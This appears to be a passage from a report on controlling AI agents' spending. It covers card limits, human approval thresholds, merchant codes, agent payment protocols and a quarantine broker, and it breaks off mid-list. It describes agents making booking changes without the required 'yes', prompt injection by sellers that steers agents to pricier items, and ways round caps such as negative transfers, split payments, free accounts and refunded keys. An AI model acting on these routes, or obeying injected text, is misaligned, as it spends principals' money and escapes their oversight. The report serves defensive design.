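Default limits can mislead a principal who wants to combine them with other limits. If a customer sets no limits on a new card, Stripe applies one of $500 a day, which allows $15,000 over 30 days. As the documentation is worded, this default applies only to cards with no other limits. A customer who adds only a $100 per-purchase limit may therefore lose the daily limit, leaving the account balance as the only cap on total spending.

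Systems also differ in how they handle overlapping limits. If one rule allows $100 per purchase and another allows $50, Stripe applies the $50 limit. Wang's protocol approves a purchase if any one policy allows it, so an agent with the same two limits could spend $100 per purchase. A principal could not tighten the first policy by adding a stricter one.

### Splitting a budget between agents

An agent can pass part of its work to other agents, which may need money too. If each one receives a copy of the original $500 limit, five agents can spend $2,500 in total. The safe rule is to subtract whatever an agent hands over from its own allowance. An agent that starts with $500 and gives $200 to another has $300 left, so the two together can still spend only $500.

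*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) builds this rule into a software library that controls which tools an agent can use at each step of a task. Its budgets cover dollars, tool calls and tokens. An agent with a dollar limit can't create another agent without one, which would otherwise be a simple way around the rule.

An early version of the library, 0.0.3, had two bugs. It accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own allowance by handing over a negative sum. An agent with $500 that handed over −$200 would have 500 − (−200) = $700. The software that ran the agents also ignored a dollar budget that had reached zero, so an agent could keep working after its money had run out. Sikaroudi fixed both bugs in version 0.0.4.

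These were ordinary programming errors in a library designed to enforce limits. A principal should therefore test that a system refuses a purchase above the cap, instead of relying on the number in the settings. *TrustBound* avoids the negative-amount bug by rejecting negative entries before writing to the ledger. In Concordat, the application also has to report dollar costs, because the library has no data on what models charge, and unreported costs don't count toward the cap.

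A different approach is to count each purchase at every level. In Wang's protocol, a sub-agent's limit comes out of its parent's remaining budget, and each of its purchases also counts against the parent. The principal must sign a certificate before a sub-agent can exist. Dividing a budget in advance can leave unspent money unavailable to other tasks. In *TrustBound*, if one task has claimed $300 of a $500 travel budget, that $300 stays reserved even after the system stops the task from spending more, because some of it may already have been spent.

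Stripe lets a business that issues cards set one spending limit for a cardholder, either a person or a company, across all of their cards. A cardholder with a $500 limit and twenty cards can spend only $500 in total. A replacement card also keeps the spending history of the card it replaces, so an agent can't reset its limit by reporting a card lost.

### Asking a person

A system can hold a large purchase until a person approves it, rather than refusing it. The principal sets a threshold, such as $200, and the agent buys anything up to that amount on its own. Suppose the studio's agent makes 40 purchases a month, of which ten cost more than $50 and two cost more than $200. The owner would review all 40 if every purchase needed approval, ten with a $50 threshold and two with a $200 threshold. Raising the threshold from $50 to $200 saves the owner eight reviews a month, but the agent then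 makes eight purchases of more than $50 that nobody has checked.

Having a person review an agent's payments is worthwhile only when the payments are large enough. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) studied agents that pay for online services, with a median payment of $0.007. They assumed that a person's review costs $1, which is 143 times as much. In their test, running a fraud detector and reviewing the payments it flagged cost $138 and protected $18 of payments. With the same detector, the cost would about equal the value protected at a median payment of $0.05, and review becomes affordable once payments are in dollars. The break-even figure is only a rough guide because the traffic was artificial and based on one system's records, in which a single agent made 82% of the payments.

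For very small payments, Srivastava and Paul conclude that a person should review the agent once there is enough evidence of a problem, instead of reviewing each payment. A total cap limits how much the agent can spend before that review.

Splitting a large purchase into several small ones can also get around a threshold. With a $100 threshold, a $240 order would need approval, but three payments of $80 would not. Srivastava and Paul treat this as a type of fraud. Their detector flagged it in 53% of 30 test sessions, with a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. Applying the threshold to each seller's running total, as well as to each payment, would catch the simplest cases.

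Frequent approval requests also make people careless. In Wang's example, an attacker triggers 50 requests in 30 minutes, until the principal starts approving them without reading. The protocol sets deadlines for requests but does not limit how many an agent can make. Narayanan and Kapoor's worry that a human reviewer becomes a rubber stamp therefore applies to spending too.

A person also can't realistically approve a purchase while the card payment is under way. According to Stripe's *Issuing authorizations*, a business's server has two seconds to answer a payment request, after which the payment is approved or declined according to the business's default setting. This is long enough for a program but not for someone who has to find a phone and read a message. The agent therefore has to ask for approval before checkout, or the program has to decline the payment and let the agent try again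 once a person has approved it.

The approval rule should not exist only in the agent's instructions. Sikaroudi tested airline-booking agents that had to get an explicit "yes" before making a change. The simulated customers first responded with pressure, such as telling the agent to just do it and stop asking. With the rule in its instructions, an agent running on GPT-4.1 changed bookings without a "yes" in 13 of 50 tasks, and one running on Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 29 of 128 runs.

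With Concordat, the agents made no such changes, because the software withheld the tools for changing a booking until the customer said "yes". The test used the same definition of "yes" as the software, so that result was certain in advance. The more useful evidence is how often the written rule failed and the fact that the agents completed about as many tasks with the restriction as without it.

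### Where to enforce the cap

A spending cap is only as reliable as the system that enforces it. A principal can choose the agent's own software, the card issuer or a crypto wallet to enforce it.

| Place of enforcement | Information available for the decision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own software | The task, the item and spending through every card and wallet | The agent may be able to change the software or pay without it |
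| The card issuer | The seller, its category and country, the amount and earlier card payments | Totals can be out of date, and the final charge can be higher |
| A smart-contract wallet | The receiving address, the token and the amount | It ignores money held elsewhere, and payments are hard to reverse |

The agent's own software has the most information. It can check the flight against the owner's request for a morning departure and add up spending on several cards from different companies. But an agent with the card number and a browser can pay without going through the program that checks the cap.

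Wang's protocol separates the agent from the key that signs payments. A separate program holds the key, checks each request against the limits and keeps a spending record that the agent can't write to. Raising a limit requires a fingerprint or face scan from the principal. Wang states that the guarantee doesn't hold if the agent can reach the signing functions directly. The paper describes how to test the protocol's security but presents the expected results as hypotheses.

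A card issuer's limit is harder to bypass because the money moves only if the issuer approves. The agent can still get around the limit if it has a tool for changing it, like the one in the Privacy.com add-on for Claude. Issuers' spending totals can also lag behind purchases. Stripe adds up spending on a "best-effort basis" and warns of a delay of up to 30 seconds. During that time, the issuer may approve purchases that together exceed the limit, like the system that approved two $80 requests at once. Software can easily make many purchases in 30 seconds, which a human shopper rarely does. Stripe also checks that the account behind the cards can cover each purchase and sets the approved amount aside, so a business can limit its risk further by keeping little money in that account.

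In a smart-contract wallet, a program on the blockchain compares each payment with the cap and updates its record in the same transaction. The network processes a contract's transactions one at a time, so two $80 payments can't both pass a $100 cap. The seller also receives exactly the approved amount. This makes the wallet the closest of the three to the ideal form of the algorithm.

The wallet's limits hold only if the agent doesn't also have the owner's key, which can usually change the rules, and they cover only the money in that wallet. If the owner sets a separate limit for each token, as in Wang's protocol, an agent with a $100 limit in each of three dollar stablecoins can spend $300. The program can identify a receiving address but not the business behind it, so it has even less information about the purchase than a card issuer does.

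### From authorisation to clearing

The amount a card issuer approves at authorisation is not always the amount the seller collects at clearing. On Stripe's cards, a payment goes through these stages:

1. The issuer checks the card, the balance and the spending limits. If the business has its own approval program, the issuer then asks it for a decision.
2. After approval, the issuer holds the amount, which works like a reservation.
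3. The seller can reduce or cancel the request, or ask to increase it. A hotel that has authorised $100 might ask for another $20 for room service.
4. The seller collects the final amount, a step that Stripe calls capture.

Clearing normally happens within 24 hours, according to Stripe's *Issuing transactions*, but hotels, airlines and car rental companies have up to 31 days. Spending limits and the card's status have no effect at this stage, so the seller can still collect the money if the owner cancels the card after the issuer has approved a purchase.

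The hotel's extra $20 is relatively easy to control because it arrives as a new request, which the business can decline. Tips are harder to control. In the United States, a restaurant can authorise the price of a meal and then collect more once the customer has added a tip, according to Stripe's guide for sellers, *Collect on-receipt tips*. In Stripe's example, a payment approved at $75 settles at $92, almost 23% higher. If purchases authorised up to a $500 limit all grew by the same proportion, the principal would pay about $613.

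A purchase in a foreign currency can also cost more than expected, because the amount is not final until the transaction clears. At a US fuel pump, the card issuer receives a request for $1 and holds $100 by default, because nobody knows yet how much fuel the driver will buy.

A seller can collect money without the issuer's approval, which is known as a force post. Stripe's *Issuing lifecycle controls* describes a $5 charge that arrives after the issuer has cancelled the card. The issuer has to process it under the card networks' rules. HCB, a US service that manages money for non-profit groups, says in *card transactions* that a seller can force through a payment the issuer declined. HCB also can't reject a charge above the approved amount, so an organisation's balance can fall below zero.

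The algorithm's conditions can also fail when a seller is slow to claim a payment. Stripe can release the money it is holding if the seller has not claimed it after some time, but the seller may still claim it later. By then, the agent could have spent the same money on something else.

Someone who notices an incorrect charge can dispute it. In the example of the $92 payment, the business would dispute the extra $17, and Stripe gives it 110 days after clearing to submit the claim. A dispute may recover the money, but it can't prevent the overcharge. If final charges often exceed the approved amounts, the principal can set the limit below the actual budget. An agent with a $400 limit would stay within $500 as long as final charges were no more than 25% above the approved ones. No fixed margin covers force posts, because the seller chooses the amount.

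*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) shows what would be required to strictly guarantee that an agent stays within its budget. In its payment system, a program outside the agent records a seller and a maximum amount in a ledger before asking a payment company to issue a card or other instruction with that maximum. The recorded amounts can't total more than the budget. The guarantee holds only if the payment company keeps all charges, including fees and retries, within each maximum and accepts no charge without an instruction. The paper names single-use virtual cards as one possible instrument, but cards that allow tips and force posts don't meet these conditions.

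Clearing also covers only charges that reach the card. If the agent signs a contract that commits the studio to pay next year, the cap does not count that debt.

### Single-use cards and merchant locks

A virtual card can have rules that would be impractical on a card a person uses every day. For example, a single-use card stops working after one payment, so anyone who later steals the number from the seller or from the systems that run the agent can't make new purchases with it. A subscription can't renew on the card either, although the seller may still claim that the customer owes the money.

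An issuer that limits how many payments a card can make has to decide what counts as a payment. Sellers often request $1 or less to check that a card works, without collecting the money. Stripe doesn't count these requests toward the limit unless the seller collects the money, and it allows no more of them than the number of payments the card permits. With the single-use cards described in *Create Single Use Virtual Cards*, a guide from another card company, Fluz, a test request may lock the card before the agent has bought anything.

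Fluz also warns about combining single use with a monthly limit, because if someone unlocks a used card the following month, its full limit is available again. A lifetime limit avoids this. Letting a card expire is a poor substitute for cancelling it, because Stripe allows recurring payments to continue on expired cards.

A single-use card limits the number of payments but not the choice of seller. If the studio gave its agent a single-use card with a $400 limit for the flight, the agent could spend it on web hosting instead. A merchant lock restricts a card to one seller but lets the agent pay that seller repeatedly, which suits a monthly software subscription. To limit the agent to one ticket from one airline, the studio would need a single-use card with a merchant lock and a cap, though the agent could still buy the wrong ticket.

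Merchant locks depend on recognising the seller. A large company may have many merchant numbers for its shops, websites and countries, and the name on a card payment may not match the name on the website. Stripe's documentation describes rules based on merchant numbers as a private preview, open to customers who request access. A business can also write its own program to compare the name in each request with the expected seller, which Stripe suggests storing with the card.

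### Merchant category codes

Category rules are more flexible than a lock because the principal doesn't have to name every seller. When a business starts accepting cards, its bank or payment company gives it a merchant category code based on its main line of business. A card for an AI agent that books travel, for example, might work only at airlines and hotels. The agent could use any airline, including one the principal had never heard of, but the issuer would decline a payment to a clothes shop or a cloud company.

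A merchant category rule limits the kinds of action an agent can take, as the lack of a legal identity does. It removes from the agent's budget set every good sold only by forbidden merchants.

The limit is only as precise as the information in the payment request. A sample request from Stripe is for $99 at a business called Acme Supplies, with category code 5045, which covers computers and software. It includes the seller's city and country but no list of goods, so the $99 could be for a keyboard or for a program that sends e-mail to thousands of strangers. Sometimes more detail arrives, but too late. On cards for company vehicles, for example, Stripe receives some information about a fuel purchase only after the driver has filled the tank.

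The codes are even less useful for general marketplaces. A site that sells books, phones, tools and gift cards may have a single code for all of them, so if the principal allows that code for printer paper, the agent can buy everything else there too. It can then spend the gift cards at other shops. A rule against computing companies can also miss resellers. A consultancy that rents out cloud servers may have a code for business services, so the rule would not stop the agent from renting a server there.

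Even a correct merchant category code can be of little use for judging whether a purchase is harmful. A marketplace for online work would probably have the same code whether the agent paid for app testers or for followers. An advertising platform's code is the same for an honest advertisement and a false one.

Limits on particular categories also cause mistakes. Stripe explains that such a limit does not restrict spending in other categories. If the studio sets only a limit of $100 a month on advertising, the agent can still spend more than $100 at a software company. To prevent this, the studio also needs a list of allowed categories or a limit on total spending.

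A principal can write a category rule as a blocklist or an allowlist. A blocklist lets the agent pay any kind of seller the principal forgot to forbid. An allowlist is safer because the agent can pay only approved kinds of seller, but it also blocks useful purchases from kinds the principal forgot to approve.

### The cost of a strict list of sellers

The narrowest merchant restriction is a short list of named sellers. Suppose the studio allows its agent to buy from only three airlines, the cheapest of which charges $390 for a morning flight. A fourth airline sells a similar ticket for $310. The agent has to spend $80 more or ask the owner to approve the fourth airline. If none of the three flies to that city, the agent can't do the job.

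When a seller is missing from the list, buying from it means interrupting the owner, and avoiding it can cost money. If 30 of the agent's 40 monthly purchases are from sellers on the list, the owner has to deal with the other ten, the same number as with a $50 approval threshold. The owner also has to keep the list up to date. In Wang's protocol, the principal has to confirm each new address on the list, and removing the list entirely requires a fingerprint or face scan. These steps make it harder for an agent or an attacker to widen the list, but they also slow down legitimate changes.

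A list of approved merchants works best when the principal knows in advance what the agent should buy, as with regular supplier payments. It works much less well when the agent also has to find a new seller. An agent that compares prices for office chairs is of little use if it can order only from the shop the company already uses.

In Bottleneck Labs' trial, however, a card restricted to the Qwen agent's original e-mail provider would have declined the payment to Mailjet, but it would not have stopped the invoices the agent later sent through Stripe.

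How much a list restricts the agent also depends on what the approved sellers offer. An airline sells mostly flights, so a card that works only there leaves the agent with few options. A large cloud company sells web hosting, bulk e-mail, databases and access to AI models. Even if it were the only approved seller, the agent could still build an online shop, run a newsletter or send thousands of fraudulent messages.

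## Agent payment protocols

When the design studio's agent pays for a flight by card, the issuer learns the seller, the amount and the category code, but neither the issuer nor the airline knows what the owner asked the agent to buy. An agent payment protocol is a shared technical standard that lets the agent prove its principal allowed the purchase and lets the seller collect the money.

On an ordinary website, the customer's click on "buy" is the evidence of permission. If an agent clicks instead and the owner later says she never wanted the item, it is hard to tell whether the agent misunderstood her, a thief had her card number or she changed her mind. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists three things that current payment systems cannot establish: whether the user authorised this particular purchase, whether the agent's request reflects what the user wanted, and who is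 accountable for a mistake. A digital signature is good evidence of authorisation but much weaker evidence of what the user wanted.

### AP2 and its mandates

Google announced AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, with more than 60 companies in September 2025, according to IBM's *AI gets a wallet*. In April 2026, Google released version 0.2 and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the FIDO group now developing it, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026). The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* notes that 0.2 is a pre-release number, so the details may still change.

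AP2 is built around mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a principal allowed an agent to buy and on what terms. The signer signs a mandate with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If someone changes even one character of the mandate afterwards, the check fails.

The first version had an "intent mandate" for the user's instructions and a "cart mandate" for the exact order. Version 0.2 has a checkout mandate, which covers the goods and goes to the seller, and a payment mandate, which covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. This way, the bank doesn't need to see what the user is buying. Each mandate can be open, which sets conditions for a future purchase, or closed, which approves one particular order.

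| Mandate | What it contains | Who signs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | Acceptable items and sellers | The user | The seller |
| Closed checkout | The exact order | The user if present, otherwise the agent | The seller |
| Open payment | Limits on the amount, payee, payment method and dates | The user | The credential provider, the card network and the seller's payment processor |
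| Closed payment | The exact amount, payee and payment method | The user if present, otherwise the agent | The same companies |

The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies the means of payment. AP2 also requires a "trusted surface", a screen on which the user reads and approves a mandate. No language model may run this screen, because a model could misdescribe what the user is signing.

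### Buying with the owner present

If the studio's owner is available to approve the flight, the purchase goes like this:

1. The agent puts together an order, and the airline signs it to confirm the flight and the price.
2. The agent picks a payment method from the credential provider and drafts the two closed mandates.
3. The trusted surface shows them to the owner. She approves with a fingerprint, for example, and the surface signs both.
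4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token for this purchase.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the airline. The airline checks that the mandate matches its latest version of the order, and asks its payment processor to charge the studio.
6. The processor checks that the payment mandate belongs to this order. The processor and the airline then return signed receipts.

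Both mandates contain the same hash, a short code calculated from the airline's signed order. Any change to the order would produce a different hash, so a thief who stole the payment mandate couldn't use it to pay for something else. In a dispute, the hash also lets investigators match the record of the goods with the record of the payment. AP2 doesn't specify who should then bear the loss.

In one arrangement, a wallet or banking app signs the mandate with a key tied to the agent's owner. In another, the company that provides the agent signs after the owner has approved the purchase on its screen, and each seller decides whether to trust that company. The second kind of mandate proves only that the company vouches for the owner's approval. The company also has to keep its signing key away from the agent, which could otherwise approve its own purchases.

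### Buying while the owner is away

Suppose the owner wants a morning flight for less than $400 but doesn't want to wait while the agent looks for one. She signs an open payment mandate that allows up to $400, the studio's card and any of three airlines. She also signs an open checkout mandate that lists acceptable flights. Both contain the agent's public key, so a copy is useless to anyone without the agent's private key. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends that both mandates expire as soon as the task allows.

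When the agent finds a flight, it signs the closed mandates itself and presents them along with the owner's open mandates. The airline checks the order against the list of flights, and the credential provider checks the amount and the payee.

An ordinary virtual card with a $400 limit would also cap the price, but its issuer couldn't check that the flight leaves in the morning. Even with AP2, the time of day is harder to check than the price. AP2's built-in rule for goods takes a list of item numbers, so somebody has to list each acceptable morning flight. Developers can define other rules, such as one for departure times, but a seller that doesn't recognise a rule has to treat it as failed. The seller may then ask the owner to approve the order herself, which is safe but means the agent can't complete the purchase alone.

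The rule for goods is otherwise strict. If the mandate asks for one ticket on either of two flights, the airline has to reject an order for both flights, or for one flight and a hotel voucher. But the list gives only item numbers and titles, not prices, so an airline that normally charges $310 could raise the fare to $399 and still satisfy the mandate.

An owner can also let the agent reuse a mandate, for instance once a month up to a total budget. Whoever checks the mandate then has to keep a running total, as with any spending cap.

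The danger with a single-purchase mandate is that the agent uses it twice. AP2 forbids the agent to present another order until it has a receipt showing that the previous one was rejected. The agent's software has to enforce this rule in a part that the language model doesn't control. Credential providers and card networks may reject overlapping orders, but AP2 doesn't oblige them to. If the agent's software lacked the safeguard and nobody else rejected the second order, the agent could spend $800 on flights with a $400 mandate.

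The documentation is also inconsistent about the unit for payment limits. It defines them in cents, and one example writes a $200 limit as 20000, but another writes a limit as 100.50. A company that read 20000 as dollars would allow a payment of up to $20,000. The error is easy to fix, but until it is fixed, companies should test that they read each other's mandates the same way.

### OpenAI and Stripe's shared payment tokens

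OpenAI and Stripe announced their Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) thirteen days after AP2. *Protocol Deep Dive*, an overview of AP2, describes ACP as connecting an AI assistant directly to a seller's checkout and to a single payment system. When a ChatGPT user wants to buy a lamp, for instance, ChatGPT sends the shop's system a request to open a checkout. The system returns the price, tax and delivery options. After the buyer confirms the order, Stripe issues a shared payment token, ChatGPT passes it to the shop, and the shop charges it.

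The token stands in for the buyer's card number. It works at only one seller, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. A thief who stole a $60 token for the lamp shop couldn't spend it anywhere else.

These limits cover the seller, the amount and the time, but not the goods. If the assistant ordered the wrong lamp from the right shop for less than $60, the token would still work. The main protection against this mistake is the buyer's confirmation. By contrast, in AP2 the seller can check the order against a signed list even when the buyer is away.

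### Visa and Mastercard

The card networks also replace the card number with a token. Under Visa Intelligent Commerce, the cardholder approves conditions for the agent's purchases, such as a spending limit, and Visa can check each payment against those conditions.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, helps online shops identify agents that Visa has approved. Shops block many automated visitors because some are trying to steal data or test stolen cards. Under the protocol, an agent signs its requests to the shop's website, and the shop checks the signature against the public keys of approved agents. The shop can then let the agent in. *Protocol Deep Dive* notes that AP2 is broader, because its mandates also cover what the user authorised and under what conditions. However, AP2 lets sellers decide which agents to trust.

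Mastercard Agent Pay gives tokens to agents that Mastercard has registered. Mastercard and Google have also developed Verifiable Intent, a tamper-proof log of what a user authorised an agent to do. The log is compatible with AP2, and the two companies have donated it to the FIDO Alliance.

Zhang and colleagues point out that Mastercard has to authorise each Agent Pay purchase separately, which makes it poorly suited to agents that make many tiny payments. Fees are also an obstacle, because sellers in the United States often pay about 30 cents plus a percentage of the sale to process a card payment. On a one-cent purchase, the fee would be about 30 times the price.

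### x402

Coinbase, a crypto company, designed x402 for payments of this size. The name comes from code 402, "Payment Required", which the designers of the web reserved decades ago and hardly anyone used. Suppose an agent wants a weather forecast that costs one cent:

1. The agent asks the server for the forecast.
2. The server answers with code 402, the price and payment instructions.
3. The agent's wallet signs a transfer of one cent in a stablecoin.
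4. The agent repeats its request with the signed payment attached.
5. A facilitator, a service that processes payments for sellers, checks the signature and submits the transfer to a blockchain.
6. The server sends the forecast.

The agent needs no account with the seller, and nobody has to approve the purchase. But the signature proves only that someone with the wallet's key agreed to pay, and doesn't record what a principal wanted. x402 also sets no spending limit of its own. Zhang and colleagues warn about "payment–service decoupling", in which the agent pays but doesn't get what it paid for. An x402 buyer can't dispute the charge as a card customer could, and has to rely on the seller for a refund.

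The Machine Payments Protocol, which Stripe wrote with the blockchain company Tempo, also uses HTTP status code 402 but can group many small payments into a session. The agent puts money in escrow and signs a voucher for each request, and the seller collects the total later. The seller can't collect more than the agent deposited, so the deposit also works as a spending cap.

| | Who holds the credential | Where the limit sits | Must a person be present? | Can the payment be reversed? |
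|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | A credential provider, such as a digital wallet | The signed mandates | Only to sign the open mandates | It depends on the payment method |
| OpenAI and Stripe's ACP | A payment company, which issues a token | The token (seller, amount and expiry) | In ChatGPT, to confirm each order | Usually, by refund or card dispute |
| Visa's schemes | The issuer and Visa, which supplies a token | Conditions that the cardholder approves | To approve the conditions | Usually, by refund or card dispute |
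| Mastercard Agent Pay | The issuer and Mastercard, which supplies a token | Conditions attached to the agent's permission | To give permission | Usually, by refund or card dispute |
| x402 | The agent's wallet | The wallet or the agent's software | No | Only if the seller sends a refund |

### Combining protocols, and how many people use them

A purchase can involve several of these protocols because they do different jobs. In a sample from the AP2 documentation, a user signs mandates and the agent then pays through x402. The mandates provide a record of permission, which x402 lacks, but the payment is still hard to reverse.

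PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win and advises sellers not to wait for one. McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) reports that Visa, Mastercard and the Singapore-based payments company Ant International are working to make their protocols compatible.

For now, a principal can't assume that a seller will check a mandate. AP2 can run on top of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for the rest of the shopping process. According to the UCP documentation, the mandate check applies only if both the seller and the agent's platform declare support for it.

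Good evidence on how much people use the protocols is scarce. The 60 companies that joined Google's announcement are partners, and their number says nothing about purchases. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on agents that trade and pay, assessed several of the protocols in early 2026. It found no widely adopted implementation of AP2 and only early deployment of x402. It rated the Machine Payments Protocol as the most mature of those it compared. (The "ACP" in this review is a different protocol, from the crypto project Virtuals.)

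### Valid signatures and manipulated choices

A valid signature shows that the principal permitted a purchase, but not that the agent chose it without being manipulated. A shopping agent has to read product pages, reviews and messages from sellers, and its language model can mistake this text for instructions. Attackers can plant text that changes what the model does, which is known as prompt injection.

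Suppose three airlines sell a suitable morning flight, for $310, $350 and $395. The most expensive airline adds text to its website that makes the agent disregard the other two. The agent buys the $395 ticket, and the studio pays $85 more than it needed to. The payment still passes every check, because the airline's signature is valid, the flight is on the owner's list, the price is below $400 and the agent signed with the right key.

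The owner's presence might not help, because the trusted surface would show her a real flight at its real price but not the $310 flight that the agent had ignored. She would have to compare fares herself to find that flight. An agent already under an attacker's influence when it drafts an open mandate could also leave the cheaper flights off the list.

AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection at present, and it treats every language model in the system as a potential attacker. It relies on the mandate to limit the damage when the agent chooses badly. The mandate does protect the studio, which can't lose more than $400 on a single purchase. But the same text can influence every agent that reads it. If it misleads 1,000 agents into spending $85 more each, the airline gains $85,000 without breaking any buyer's limit. *Runtime Authorization for Resources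 Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that a mandate also doesn't determine what the agent can do with the thing it buys.

In *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), researchers built a shopping agent that used AP2 and ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then carried out such attacks on it with simple prompts. One attack changed how the agent ranked products. Another got it to reveal a user's sensitive data, which a mandate doesn't prevent because it restricts purchases, not what an agent discloses. The study tested a single prototype built before version 0.2, but the newer version wouldn't prevent the ranking attack because its checks begin only after the agent has chosen a product.

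How easily an agent falls for seller text depends heavily on the model. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, tested this in a simulated market where AI agents shopped for customers and other agents represented businesses. Some businesses tried to manipulate the shoppers with methods ranging from fake credentials to prompt injection. Under prompt injection, shoppers running on GPT-4o and two smaller models sent all their payments to the manipulative businesses. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack in the test. None of these models is current, and newer ones may do better, but attackers will also improve their methods. A seller can't tell from a mandate's signature which model made the choice.

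The two research reviews reach similar conclusions in different ways. Zhang and colleagues divide a payment into discovery, authorisation, execution and accounting. One of the problems they identify is "misuse under valid authorization", in which a payment satisfies every rule but doesn't serve the principal. Another is that a payment's record may be only loosely connected to what the principal intended. In x402, for example, the seller writes the payment terms and the agent accepts them.

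Mao and colleagues divided the system into layers, such as the model's reasoning, its tools and the movement of money. For each pair of layers, they asked whether an attack on one could cause harm in the other while avoiding its defences. They found 12 types of attack, including ones in which text from a seller leads to an unauthorised payment.

Their review draws on 142 papers, protocol documents and reports, but it doesn't measure how often the attacks succeed. They mark some of the 12 as more speculative because few published cases support them. To test their classification, two people independently labelled 30 examples. Agreement was high, at 0.87 where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but it was calculated only for the 17 examples that both people had labelled in full.

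### Proposed defences

A narrow mandate reduces what a dishonest seller can gain. If the owner had named the $310 flight and set a limit of $320, the other airline would have gained nothing from the text on its website. But she would then have had to compare the flights herself, which is what she wanted the agent to do.

Another approach is to put ordinary software between the agent and the payment. Stantchev (2026), in *Hardening x402*, describes a program that applies four controls to each x402 payment before the wallet signs it:

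- It removes personal data from the text that accompanies the payment.
- It enforces limits on the amount per payment, per day and per seller.
- It blocks duplicate payments.
- It keeps a log in which later changes are detectable.

The spending limits address a real weakness, since a dishonest server can inflate its price or trap the agent in a loop of small charges. Duplicate payments may be less of a threat than Stantchev suggests when he warns that someone could intercept a signed payment and submit it again. In x402's usual arrangement, the stablecoin's program accepts each signed transfer only once.

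The paper's main experiment tests only the removal of personal data. An x402 payment includes a web address, a description and a reason, and any of them may contain a name or an e-mail address, which then reaches the seller and the facilitator. Stantchev generated 2,000 artificial sets of these texts, of which 722 contained personal data, and tried 42 configurations of the filter. With the recommended configuration, 97% of the items that the filter flagged were personal data. Its combined score for precision and completeness (F1) was 0.898, which implies that it caught about 83% of the personal data. The filter took less than 6 milliseconds in 99% of cases.

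These results provide little evidence about real traffic, because the texts came from templates, and none about manipulation. The security tests of APEX, the experimental system with the weak daily cap, have the same limits. APEX applies the code-402 method to simulated bank payments instead of crypto. It blocked all 20 attempts to reuse a payment token and all 20 attempts to use an invalid one, but these were repeated runs of scripted attacks against fixed code, so they confirm only that the checks work as written.

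A seller can manipulate an agent without forging or reusing anything. If text on a website persuades an agent to buy a worthless report for $5 when the limit is $10 per payment, the agent's request contains no personal data, doesn't duplicate an earlier request and is within the limit. Stantchev's program would approve the request and log it accurately.

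## Why a budget does not limit what a purchase permits

A plane ticket is good for one flight, but a rented server comes with a login or key that the agent can use repeatedly. What it permits depends on how the cloud company has configured the server. Zhu and Wang distinguish between authorising a purchase and authorising the use of what it delivers, and call the space between them the "post-fulfillment activation gap". Spending caps and signed mandates apply only to the purchase.

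### Purchases that stay within budget

In one of Zhu and Wang's hypothetical cases, an agent has $20 to spend on an isolated server that can only read data. The price, the mandate and the delivery receipt are all in order, but the server comes with an administrator's key that also allows actions over outside networks. The purchase stays within the budget, yet the agent can now do far more than the principal intended.

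An agent may be allowed only one helper program at a time, yet get four free ones by signing up under different names. Its total spending is $0, which satisfies any cap. To infer a limit on harm from a limit on spending, the principal would need a constant k for which H(x) ≤ k(p·x). If a free account can do any harm, no such k exists, because the price is zero and the right-hand side is therefore zero for every k.

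Refunds cause a similar problem, because a seller can return the money without cancelling the key. Suppose an agent with a $20 budget buys a $20 key, gets a refund while the key still works, and uses the money to buy another. After five purchases and four such refunds, the principal has paid $20 and the agent has five working keys.

Agents can already make purchases that come with access credentials. In April, the web-hosting company Cloudflare (2026) announced a service, designed with Stripe, through which an agent can open an account, buy a domain name and receive an API token for putting software online. A person has to accept the terms of service. Stripe sets a default spending limit of $100 a month per provider, but the announcement describes no limit on what the token permits. If the user already has a Cloudflare account, they grant the agent access to that account instead of having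 it open a new one. An agent that buys a $10 domain could therefore get access to an empty account or to one that already runs the studio's website, depending on what the owner grants.

*Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, by Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque, describes how an agent can run one command and get an account, a token and a live website for free, without signing up. Cloudflare deletes the account after 60 minutes unless a person claims it. This deadline restricts the agent, but a spending cap of $0 would not, because the account is free.

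### What a payment record leaves out

Zhu and Wang prove that software cannot close the gap by looking only at transaction records. Let z be everything the software sees: who placed the order, the amount, the mandate, the product's name and the receipt. Suppose the same z can lead to either of two deliveries. One is a server with a read-only key, which the principal would accept, and the other is a server with an administrator's key, which the principal would not. The decision is a function f(z), so it has to be the same for both:

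- If f(z) is "allow", the agent can get the administrator's key.
- If f(z) is "refuse" or "wait", the agent can't use the harmless server.

The proof is valid, but it applies only where the two deliveries have identical records. A more detailed order might distinguish them, and Zhu and Wang accept that a mandate could contain a condition precise enough to do so. Software that refuses every purchase is safe but useless. To be both safe and useful, software must inspect what the provider delivered or have a reliable guarantee of the most the delivery could permit.

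### Quarantine before use

Zhu and Wang propose a broker, a program that stands between the agent and its providers. It handles each purchase in six steps:

1. **Propose.** The agent asks for a server, and the broker checks the provider, the purpose and the type of product against the principal's rules. Approval covers the order but not the use of whatever arrives.
2. **Reserve.** The broker sets aside the money, as a spending cap does.
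3. **Dispatch.** It saves the order and sends it to the provider with a unique key, so that a retry after a crash repeats the same order instead of creating a new one.
4. **Quarantine.** The provider's response, including any password, goes into a vault that the agent can't open.
5. **Resolve.** A program written for that provider looks up the server's actual settings, such as its permissions and network access, and translates them into a standard description. If a setting is unknown, the program assumes a worst case that the provider's evidence supports. Without one, the server stays in quarantine.
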